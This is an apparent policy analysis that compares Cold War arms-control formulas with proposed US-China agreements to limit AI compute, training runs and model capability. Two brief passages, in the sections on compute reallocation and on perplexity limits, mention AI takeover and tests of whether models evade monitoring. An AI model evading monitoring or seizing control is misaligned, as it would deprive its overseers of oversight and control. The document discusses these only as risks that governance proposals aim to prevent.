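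American negotiators could accept the higher Soviet ceiling because the agreement left out several American advantages. It didn't count warheads, and the United States led in MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. It also left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, and forward-based systems, mainly American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. American missiles were also more accurate. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, concludes that the higher Soviet ceiling kept the two arsenals roughly equivalent.

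The likely outcome without an agreement also mattered, because the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly and the United States was not. According to an assessment republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters and critics judged the agreement by different standards. Supporters compared the agreed numbers with those they expected after five years without an agreement, and found the agreement better. Critics looked at the terms themselves, which plainly favoured the Soviet Union.

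### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the easing of tension with Moscow, was among the critics. Only two senators voted against the SALT I agreements, so Jackson tried to set the terms of the next treaty. His amendment, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), asked the president to seek a treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on September 11, 1972.

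Few senators wanted to argue for inferiority, and Jackson kept his definition of equality flexible. In a speech on August 3, he meant that the two sides would have equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. A week later he meant equal launchers after adjusting for throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, which was much greater for Soviet missiles. By September he was also counting bombers. The word "intercontinental" excluded American aircraft in Europe, which suited his case.

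The amendment did not bind the president, but the next agreement was to be a treaty, which would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Officials regarded Jackson as the key vote, and Nixon let him choose the military's representative on the negotiating team.

Equal ceilings still required a decision about what to equalise, and at what level. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked whether equality meant an equal ability to strike first, an equal ability to retaliate, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or an equal ability to destroy the other country. Including bombers, the American total was about 2,200 launchers and the Soviet total about 2,500. Kissinger's staff considered equal ceilings at each of those levels and at about 1,500. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate, but Congress might not pay to build up to it. The American level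 would require only the Soviet Union to make cuts.

Officials also disagreed about how to get the Soviet Union to accept equality. James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, wanted to threaten a large American build-up. Kissinger doubted that Congress would fund one, and without funding the threat would have been hard to believe.

### Vladivostok

In October 1974, Brezhnev offered Kissinger a ten-year agreement with 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Brezhnev described the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger wrote to Ford that the United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers, and that 200 more would give the Soviet side no meaningful advantage. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers because of the likely political reaction at home.

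Brezhnev was willing to give the United States formal equality. When he and Ford met near Vladivostok on November 23, they discussed a treaty that would allow the United States 2,400 launchers and a letter in which Ford would promise not to build up to that number before the end of 1985. Kissinger called such a letter dangerous because it might not bind the next president, especially if Congress didn't know about it.

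The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, an American record, shows that the Americans placed little value on the extra launchers. Brezhnev asked about a deal in which the Soviet Union would lead in launchers and the United States in missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger answered, "from the strategic standpoint of the United States I would personally prefer it", but said domestic politics ruled it out. Ford agreed, and warned that an unequal treaty could help elect an administration less interested in good relations. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied that Soviet leaders would also face questions at home, about American bases in Europe and French and British weapons.

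Later that day Brezhnev proposed 2,400 launchers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. "Both you and we could easily explain this to our peoples," he said. The launcher ceiling allowed the United States, which had fewer than 2,400, to add some, and the MIRV ceiling allowed the Soviet Union to catch up. Ford had also offered to stop using a submarine base at Rota, in Spain, after 1983.

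Governments can insist on rights they don't intend to use, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the second day shows. Ford wanted to limit the Soviet Union to 200 of its heaviest missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Brezhnev that his country wouldn't want more than that anyway, but Brezhnev and Gromyko refused to give up the option of having more. Ford in turn kept the right to put missiles with a range of over 3,000 kilometres on bombers. Kissinger offered to bet that neither side would use these rights.

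### SALT II and what it left out

Completing the treaty took more than four years, largely because the two leaders had not agreed on how to treat certain weapons. The United States wanted to count the Soviet Backfire bomber, which Soviet officials said was not meant for attacks across oceans. The Soviet Union wanted to limit American cruise missiles because it was behind in that technology. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev finally signed SALT II in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 launchers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981.

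The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and the United States 2,283. To reach the ceiling of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254, or 10%, and the United States 33.

The forces left out of the count were less equal than the totals. Forward-based aircraft didn't count, and neither did British, French or Chinese weapons. A paper in the Reagan Library describes the Soviet decision to drop the demand to count forward-based systems as a significant concession. After Vladivostok, Kissinger told the National Security Council that those systems could do a lot of damage in a first strike. Schlesinger interrupted, "I hope you will not use that argument publicly." The Soviet Union kept its lead in throw-weight, and its Backfire bomber stayed outside the total.

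The preamble to the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) refers to "the principle of equality and equal security". American politicians needed the word "equality". Soviet negotiators had used "equal security" to argue that geography and foreign bases should count, so both sides could claim that the treaty reflected their view of fairness.

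Equal totals weren't enough to get the treaty through the Senate. Jackson thought it fell well short of the amendment, and Carter stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments still said they would respect the limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

Negotiators on AI would face questions like those raised by allied forces. If a treaty limited compute inside the United States, Chinese officials would surely ask about American companies' data centres in Europe and the Gulf. The American side could ask about capacity that Chinese firms rent in South-East Asia. Leaving both out might make an equal ceiling easier to sign, but each side could then keep adding compute abroad.

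### Central Europe: a ceiling or a percentage

An equal ceiling and an equal-percentage rule competed directly in the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), which opened in Vienna in October 1973. The talks covered troops in seven Central European countries, including both German states. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes the first seven years. NATO, the American-led alliance, counted 777,000 ground troops of its own and 925,000 for the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. It proposed the same ceiling for each side, about 700,000. The Pact proposed that each side cut its forces by about 17%.

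| On NATO's 1973 count | NATO's ground troops | Pact's ground troops | NATO's cut | Pact's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 777,000 | 925,000 | none | none |
| Common ceiling of 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 77,000 | 225,000 |
| Both cut by 17% | 645,000 | 768,000 | 132,000 | 157,000 |

Both formulas were simple and treated the sides equally in some way, so neither was the obvious choice. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, the Soviet delegation even objected to the word "balanced" in the name of the talks and insisted on "equal security" instead.

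In June 1976 the Pact presented its own figures for the first time. It said it had 805,000 ground troops, over 150,000 fewer than NATO estimated. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted only people doing jobs that normally belonged to ground forces.

How much the choice of formula mattered depended on whose troop count was used. NATO by then had about 791,000 ground troops. On the Pact's figures, the two sides were almost equal, so a ceiling of 700,000 would have required similar cuts of 105,000 from the Pact and 91,000 from NATO. On NATO's figures, the Pact would have had to remove more than 260,000. In June 1978 the Pact accepted the common ceiling, on condition that NATO accept the Pact's figures. NATO believed the Pact had conceded the principle but was still keeping its extra troops.

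In theory, the two sides could have agreed on a ceiling of 700,000 without agreeing on how many troops there were. But NATO wanted to know how large a withdrawal to expect, and it had no other good way to check that the Pact had reached the limit. The same problem could arise with compute. A country with hidden chips could accept an equal ceiling, claim to be below it already, and remove nothing.

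In December 1975 NATO offered to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 aircraft and 36 missile launchers in return for a larger Soviet cut, but the offer didn't break the deadlock.

The alliances also disagreed about limits for individual countries. West Germany supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area, and the Pact feared that it would expand its army as other members withdrew theirs. NATO wanted a collective ceiling so that one member could make up for another's cuts. In 1979 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, suggested that no country should provide more than half of its alliance's troops, and the Pact proposed something similar a year later.

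Neither side badly needed a treaty. American officials had wanted the talks partly to head off demands in Congress to bring troops home from Europe without any Soviet cuts. The Soviet government had joined in exchange for Western participation in a European security conference. Both could get what they wanted by continuing to negotiate. If they failed to agree, each would keep the troops it had, which was a much more comfortable fallback than a race that might end in catastrophe.

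A CIA document describes a later Eastern draft that proposed common ceilings of 700,000 ground and 200,000 air force personnel within three years. But the two sides still disagreed about verification, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

### The CFE treaty

By then the Soviet Union had changed its position. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, in 1986 and 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, conceded that NATO could reasonably see the larger Soviet forces as a threat. He accepted that the side with larger forces should cut more, and that inspectors should check the cuts on site.

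Some Western politicians doubted this. A speaker in the Congressional Record (1988) pointed out that under the Pact's June 1986 proposal, both sides would still cut their land and air forces by about 25%. The speaker said equal percentages were unacceptable because the Pact had at least three times as many tanks as NATO. In December 1988 Gorbachev gave stronger evidence of a change by announcing that six tank divisions, with 50,000 men, would leave Central Europe whatever NATO did. The following month, 23 countries agreed that new talks should aim for equal forces through unequal cuts.

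The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

In early 1989 the Pact had published figures showing that it had 59,470 tanks and NATO had 30,690. By that count, the ceiling would remove two-thirds of the Pact's tanks and one-third of NATO's. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks*, published during the negotiations, projected that the Pact would dismantle over 30,000 tanks, 25,000 armoured troop carriers and at least 20,000 artillery pieces.

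The old dispute over data was less of an obstacle, because the Pact now admitted that it had more tanks, and inspectors can count tanks more easily than soldiers. But the Soviet army softened the limits before the signing by moving thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply.

### China and the larger arsenals

The United States and Russia kept to equal limits after the Cold War. New START, which they signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. China has never joined such a treaty. In July 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing for three-way talks, the Chinese arms control official Fu Cong said that China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level, but that this was not going to happen.

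China then had about 300 warheads, and the United States had nearly 6,000, including retired ones. Fu was in effect offering an equal ceiling at the follower's level, which would have required the United States to give up about 95% of its warheads. This offer resembles the ceiling of 10 in the compute example, which no leader would accept.

By 2025 China had about 600 warheads, and the American lead had shrunk to between 6 to 1 and 9 to 1, depending on whether one counts retired weapons. The gap in compute is about the same size. A freeze would keep China far behind, while an equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would leave it room to grow for years. But under an equal ceiling China would presumably have to admit inspectors, which would reduce the secrecy that helps protect a small arsenal. The Chinese government says that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first, much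 as developing countries argue about emissions. It also has a reason to wait, since its bargaining position improves as its arsenal grows.

New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced its limits. Trump called for negotiations between the United States, Russia and China after Xi's visit in September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). China was still resisting in mid-November, partly because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026) reports that after the three leaders met that month, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control.

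The three governments plan to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Such talks usually cover hotlines and advance warning of missile tests, so they can proceed without a formula for dividing anything, like the new dialogue on AI.

### Why equality won

Brezhnev's remark about explaining the numbers suggests that simplicity helped. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) adds that a sweeping limit may appeal to both sides partly because neither seems to have chosen who gains from it. But "both cut by 17%" is just as simple as "700,000 each", and negotiators in Vienna were deadlocked for years over the two formulas.

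Domestic politics explains the American position at Vladivostok better than military need does. Kissinger gave Ford this reason in private, so he was probably not just exaggerating how little Congress would accept, as negotiators often do. Domestic politics explains less about why Brezhnev agreed. The Soviet side got room to catch up in MIRVs and no limit on its heaviest missiles, and the ceiling was so close to its existing forces that equality required it to give up little.

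This supports the objection that equal totals merely formalized an existing balance. The objection is largely right for SALT II, since the two sides were within 10% of each other on the chosen measure and each had advantages elsewhere.

The CFE treaty is a harder case for the objection, since the Pact had about twice as many tanks as NATO even by its own count. One could reply that the treaty ratified a balance that was about to exist, because when it was signed, Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe and Hungary's parliament had voted 232 to 0 to negotiate its way out of the Pact. But the Soviet Union had accepted unequal cuts in January 1989, ten months before the Berlin Wall fell, so the collapse of the Pact can't explain that decision.

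A better explanation is that the Soviet Union's alternative to an agreement was getting worse. Using Warsaw Pact archives, Christoph Bluth, a professor of international studies, found that Soviet military leaders in the 1980s believed the conventional balance was shifting towards the West. The Soviet Union was also struggling to pay for such a large army. Like Britain in 1922, it gave up a lead that it expected to become harder to keep. Gorbachev's own convictions clearly mattered as well, and an older Soviet leader might have kept the tanks for longer.

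The American position on compute today is closer to the Soviet position on tanks in the 1970s than to either side's position in SALT II. The United States has a large lead, and its government doesn't seem to expect to lose it soon. If Chinese chip factories narrowed that lead, an equal ceiling would require the United States to give up less.

The Senate is unlikely to push for equal limits on AI. Jackson demanded equal numbers when the United States had the lower limit, and his amendment would have allowed any treaty that gave the United States more than the Soviet Union. The United States is ahead on compute, so a senator applying the same test could accept a 9 to 1 ratio in America's favor.

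## Limits that are equal in one measure and unequal in another

SALT II allowed both superpowers the same number of launchers but left out throw-weight and American aircraft in Europe, so each side could sign an equal treaty and keep its advantages elsewhere. Negotiators have even more room for this kind of deal with AI. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications that use those models. The United States has about nine times China's compute, but its models are only a few months ahead. It would therefore give up far more under an equal limit on chips than under an equal limit on models.

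The two gaps differ so much partly because training takes up only part of a country's compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributed 77% of compute capacity to the United States and 12% to China, but noted that American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A follower can match much of the leader's training compute and still have far fewer chips for running its models and testing new ideas.

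### Equal research

In the 90:10 example, suppose each side may use at most 5 units of compute for AI research and as much as it likes for everything else. Research compute is then equal, but the leader has 85 units left for other uses and the follower has 5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If each side may instead use 15% of its compute for research, the leader gets 13.5 units and the follower 1.5, which preserves the original ratio of 9 to 1.

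| Research limit | Research (leader, follower) | Other uses (leader, follower) | Ratio in research | Ratio in other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units each | 5, 5 | 85, 5 | 1:1 | 17:1 |
| Leader may use twice as much | 10, 5 | 80, 5 | 2:1 | 16:1 |
| 15% each | 13.5, 1.5 | 76.5, 8.5 | 9:1 | 9:1 |

Parrack's figure of 17 to 1 does not assume a treaty. If China put half its compute into research, each leading American company could match that with a small fraction of its own, and the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. It could use that compute to run AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces.

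More compute also speeds up research, though not in proportion, because researchers can usefully run only so many experiments at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If the same relationship held, spending twice as much as China would make American research about 1.4 times as fast, so the United States could slow down and still extend its lead.

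A Chinese negotiator could fairly describe a limit of 5 units each as equal. But if both countries then advanced at the same speed, China would stay a few months behind, with one AI worker for every 17 American ones. Whether Beijing would accept this depends on how much it thinks research matters compared with deployment.

In the race model, if racing carried a 40% risk of catastrophe, both sides would accept any agreement that gave the leader between 53% and 87% of the influence. If all influence came from research, the leader would get only half under the 5-unit limit and would refuse it. If all influence came from other uses, the leader would get 94% and the follower would refuse. If research accounted for 55% of influence, the limit would divide influence 70:30, which is the Nash split. Both sides would do better than racing as long as research accounted for between about 18% and 92%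 of influence.

The two governments don't have to agree on that percentage. If the leader believes that research accounts for a fifth of influence, it expects to get 86% of the total. If the follower believes that research accounts for nine-tenths, it expects to get 46%. Both would sign, even though they can't both be right. This kind of disagreement makes a deal easier, unlike disagreement about who would win a race, which makes one harder.

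A limit on research also leaves the leader in almost as strong a position if the treaty ends. It would still have its other 85 units in its data centres and could switch many of them to research soon afterwards. The race would then resume at 9 to 1, whereas after an equal ceiling on total compute it would resume at parity. This should reassure a leader, but a follower might wonder how long the leader would feel any need to comply. The leader could also earn more from its larger deployment while the treaty lasted. RAND counts the ability to reinvest such gains among the American advantages that China lacks.

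### Fifteen per cent for every company

The 15% limit comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for companies published by the AI Futures Project. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Capabilities research means work that makes AI more capable, such as experimenting with better algorithms and training new models. Companies would shift the compute they saved to serving customers and to safety research.

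Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this delay most likely would not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable.

A percentage limit suits companies of similar size because it takes about the same amount of compute from each, but it would take much more from a country with 90 units of compute than from one with 10. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. If both countries spent that share, a 15% limit would make each cut its research by 77%, whereas a limit of 5 units each would make the leader cut by 91% and the follower by 22%. The percentage limit binds both sides immediately and lets neither gain on the other. China would probably regard it as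 freezing the gap, although the difference in research speed might be closer to 3 to 1 than 9 to 1.

Another drawback of the percentage rule as an international formula is that it keeps rewarding countries for building, whereas a freeze rewards building only until the counting date. Every 10 new units raise a country's research limit by 1.5. Governments could also try to raise their limits by including idle or obsolete chips in the total. Larsen and Dean would weight chips by quality and report idle ones separately, which would reduce this problem but give negotiators more to argue about.

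The gap is about 9 to 1 between the countries but only 3.5 to 1 between leading companies, partly because the United States has more of them. If every company could use the same number of units, the country with more companies would have the higher total. China would then have a reason to divide its laboratories, while a single limit for each country would encourage it to combine them.

### Equal training runs

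A limit on the size of a training run applies to each project, so governments can agree on it without mentioning countries. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues measures size in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform during training. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in a month, so China has enough compute to reach the limit many times over.

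This threshold would bind frontier developers in both countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted training compute, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released that August, took about five times. The United States and China would also be the first members of the council governing the agreement. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks, and the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train larger models. It would still have nine times as many chips as China for running existing models. China would probably see the threshold as equal, but an American government that insisted on staying ahead would see it as a concession.

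A uniform limit of 10^26 FLOP would do much less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California and New York laws both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have improved so quickly that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above that level.

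If the threshold still allowed useful training, the leader's advantage would shift from the size of its runs to their number, since it could do nine for every one the follower did. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American one. It judged that China had enough to match leading American runs of about 100,000 chips, but expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030 if trends continued. In that case, a limit on run size would help China most in later years, by preventing runs that it couldn't match. The modest runs behind this year's Claude models are a reason to doubt the forecast.

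Better algorithms also mean that a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year, so the parties would have to keep lowering it. But if the threshold is the same for every country, they could change it without reopening the question of each country's share.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only some specify a compute threshold, and two include caps on chip production. Most of the measures control how people use chips or track where chips go, through inspections, registries and licences. This suggests that people drafting AI agreements have mostly written rules about uses rather than national quotas, though the comparison covers only enforcement and may leave out some ideas about distribution.

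### Equal ability

Governments could instead limit how capable the models themselves become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed on November 22 that developers measure capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. He wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until they reach an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

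OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, makes the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI had paused some of its own training and testing in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

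For countries, this would be an equal ceiling that the leader reaches first. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732, according to 机器之心. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's scores had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier rate.

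Chinese companies could continue until they reached the same limit. For a country a few months behind, reaching it would be much quicker than building up to a compute ceiling of 90 units. The limit would also come closer than a freeze to meeting Beijing's reported demand for rules that are equally effective against American companies, since those companies would have to stop first.

The leader would lose its lead in models but could still run nine times as many copies of them. If Parrack is right that compute is the real American advantage, this would be a fairly small concession. Politicians who judge the race by who has the best model would presumably consider it a bigger one.

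A perplexity limit is also less uniform than it looks, because the score depends on how a model splits up text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and log-perplexity is the average prediction error per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 700. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, while the one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.54 and appears to be well past the limit.

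On the day of Pachocki's proposal, Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to a simple limit. OpenAI employees answered that they had made no specific proposal and that the scores were easy to adjust. Davidmanheim countered that a company proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting. Hughes gained a similar advantage in 1921 by being the first to propose a way of counting ships.

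The choice of text matters too. OpenAI measured its scores on its own computer code, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to accept a test that only an American competitor could run. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in training data also affect the scores, which makes them hard to compare or regulate across companies.

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, show how much difference reinforcement learning can make. The ability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests.

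| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also argues that developers could worsen their perplexity scores at almost no commercial cost, and that a limit would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic has an interest in resisting a measure that could make its models look worse than OpenAI's, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 uses perplexity scores that OpenAI published.

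If competition moved to reinforcement learning, the country with more compute would probably gain, because developers need a lot of it for both that stage and experiments. A limit on finished models also doesn't stop research, and Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that developers would keep accumulating better algorithms. A leader with more chips for experiments could then collect more unused improvements than its rival and pull ahead quickly if the agreement ended. Or, as Stein-Perlman suggested, China might steal them.

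According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add a broad ability score, tests of whether models evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be harder to game, but it would give two governments several numbers to disagree about.

### Equality over time

A treaty can start with unequal limits and end with equal ones, as contraction and convergence would for emissions. Suppose the leader's share of permitted compute falls by four percentage points a year, from 90% to 50% over ten years. Its share then averages 70%, which is what it would get under the Nash split when a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If the permitted total grows by about 6% a year, the leader never has to go below the 90 units of compute it already has.

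But the follower needs at least 13% to do better than racing, and it starts with 10% and takes ten months to reach 13%. The leader needs at least 53%, and its share drops below that ten months before the end. If each side compared only its current share with its original prospects in a race, the follower would prefer racing at the start and the leader would prefer it near the end.

The follower could accept a poor start if it trusted the leader to keep to the agreement in later years. The follower's average share since signing reaches 13% only after 20 months, so it would lose by signing if the leader left before then. The leader gains most from the agreement early on. If it expects permanent parity and discounts the future at 5% a year, then after about four years it would rather race than continue. This is a commitment problem. Both sides would benefit if the leader could bind itself to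 the whole path, but both know that it will later have a reason to break its promise.

Those dates assume that the leader would still win 80% of the races that end safely. If that figure instead fell steadily to 50% as the follower caught up in compute, the leader's fallback would shrink along with its share, and it would never gain by leaving. The path is therefore much more credible if the follower's new compute improves its chances in a race, and less credible if the leader can store its surplus chips or has factories that could quickly restore its advantage.

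The parties could reduce the problem by moving from 87:13 to 53:47 instead. The average would still be 70:30, and both sides would do at least as well as they would by racing throughout. But neither ratio stands out as a natural choice, and the path would never reach equality. The freeze and the equal ceiling make the original path easy to explain, but one side or the other would reject each of them.

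Equal limits on new chips would also lead to parity, though less obviously. Suppose existing chips go out of use evenly over five years, and each side may add 20 units a year. In the first year the leader retires 18 units and the follower retires 2, so their totals go from 90 and 10 to 92 and 28. After three years they have 96 and 64, and after five years they have 100 each. The rule is the same for both sides from the first day, and the leader's total never has to shrink. The Washington naval treaty brought Britain and the United States to parity in a similar way, as new ships replaced old ones.

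The leader would face parity in five years instead of ten, so it might want to leave the treaty sooner. The follower would also have to obtain 20 units a year. Chinese chip production is still small, so China might depend on American sales for much of its allowance. The United States could then delay parity by limiting those sales, without breaking the treaty.

### Shared knowledge and unsettled decisions

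In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, countries become more equal mainly by sharing what they know. The scenario recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's compute but would expect to lose its own.

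The leading companies, mostly American, would give up the most because they would have to publish their methods. Their competitors elsewhere would gain as soon as they could read and use them. The leader can't take back published research, so the follower wouldn't have to trust it to keep a promise years later. But the leader would have to trust the follower to respect the limits after catching up. China might well consider the plan equal, because both countries would have the same research and the same ability to shut the other down.

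*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the plan is only half a deal because it explains how governments would monitor compute and threaten to destroy it, but gives no procedure for deciding which uses to allow. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts it too. More generally, a practice is banned if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

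The essay's main objection is that countries sign agreements partly to have fewer things to fight over. It also suggests that no procedure is likely to satisfy both governments, because neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote. One of the scenario's writers replied that shared research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case, and invited suggestions for a better structure.

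That may be true, but fallbacks would still matter as much after signing as before. The ban in the example applies equally to both countries, yet China loses more from it because a Chinese company made the discovery. If the stronger side usually gets its way, a series of identical rules could still add up to a very unequal agreement.

The essay also questions whether China would want the deal. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in areas including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The scenario's writer accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to.

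### Do mixed formulas stay simple?

A common limit on training runs keeps most of the simplicity that makes equality a focal point. "No run above 10^24" applies to everyone and doesn't require agreement on how many chips each side has. "Both sides may use 15% for research" is just as short, but officials first have to agree on what counts as research. A perplexity limit is a single number, but few voters would understand it, and it has to be adjusted for each developer. A path to parity has obvious start and end points, but the date for reaching parity is arbitrary.

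A simple number may not be enough. In the lottery-ticket experiments, equal numbers of tickets lost much of their appeal once players knew how much a ticket was worth to each of them. Governments would also work out what each limit was worth to them, so equality in a unit that neither side cared about would have little influence. A mixed formula has the best chance when the two sides care about different things. If each side had a research limit of 5 units, Beijing could point to that equality and Washington to its lead in deployment.

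That kind of deal depends on the two sides agreeing on a boundary. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still do safety research and serve customers, and they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Companies have a commercial reason to dispute borderline cases, and rival governments would also have a strategic one. If the governments counted everything instead, the limit of 5 units each would become an equal ceiling on total compute, and the leader would have to give up 94% of its compute.
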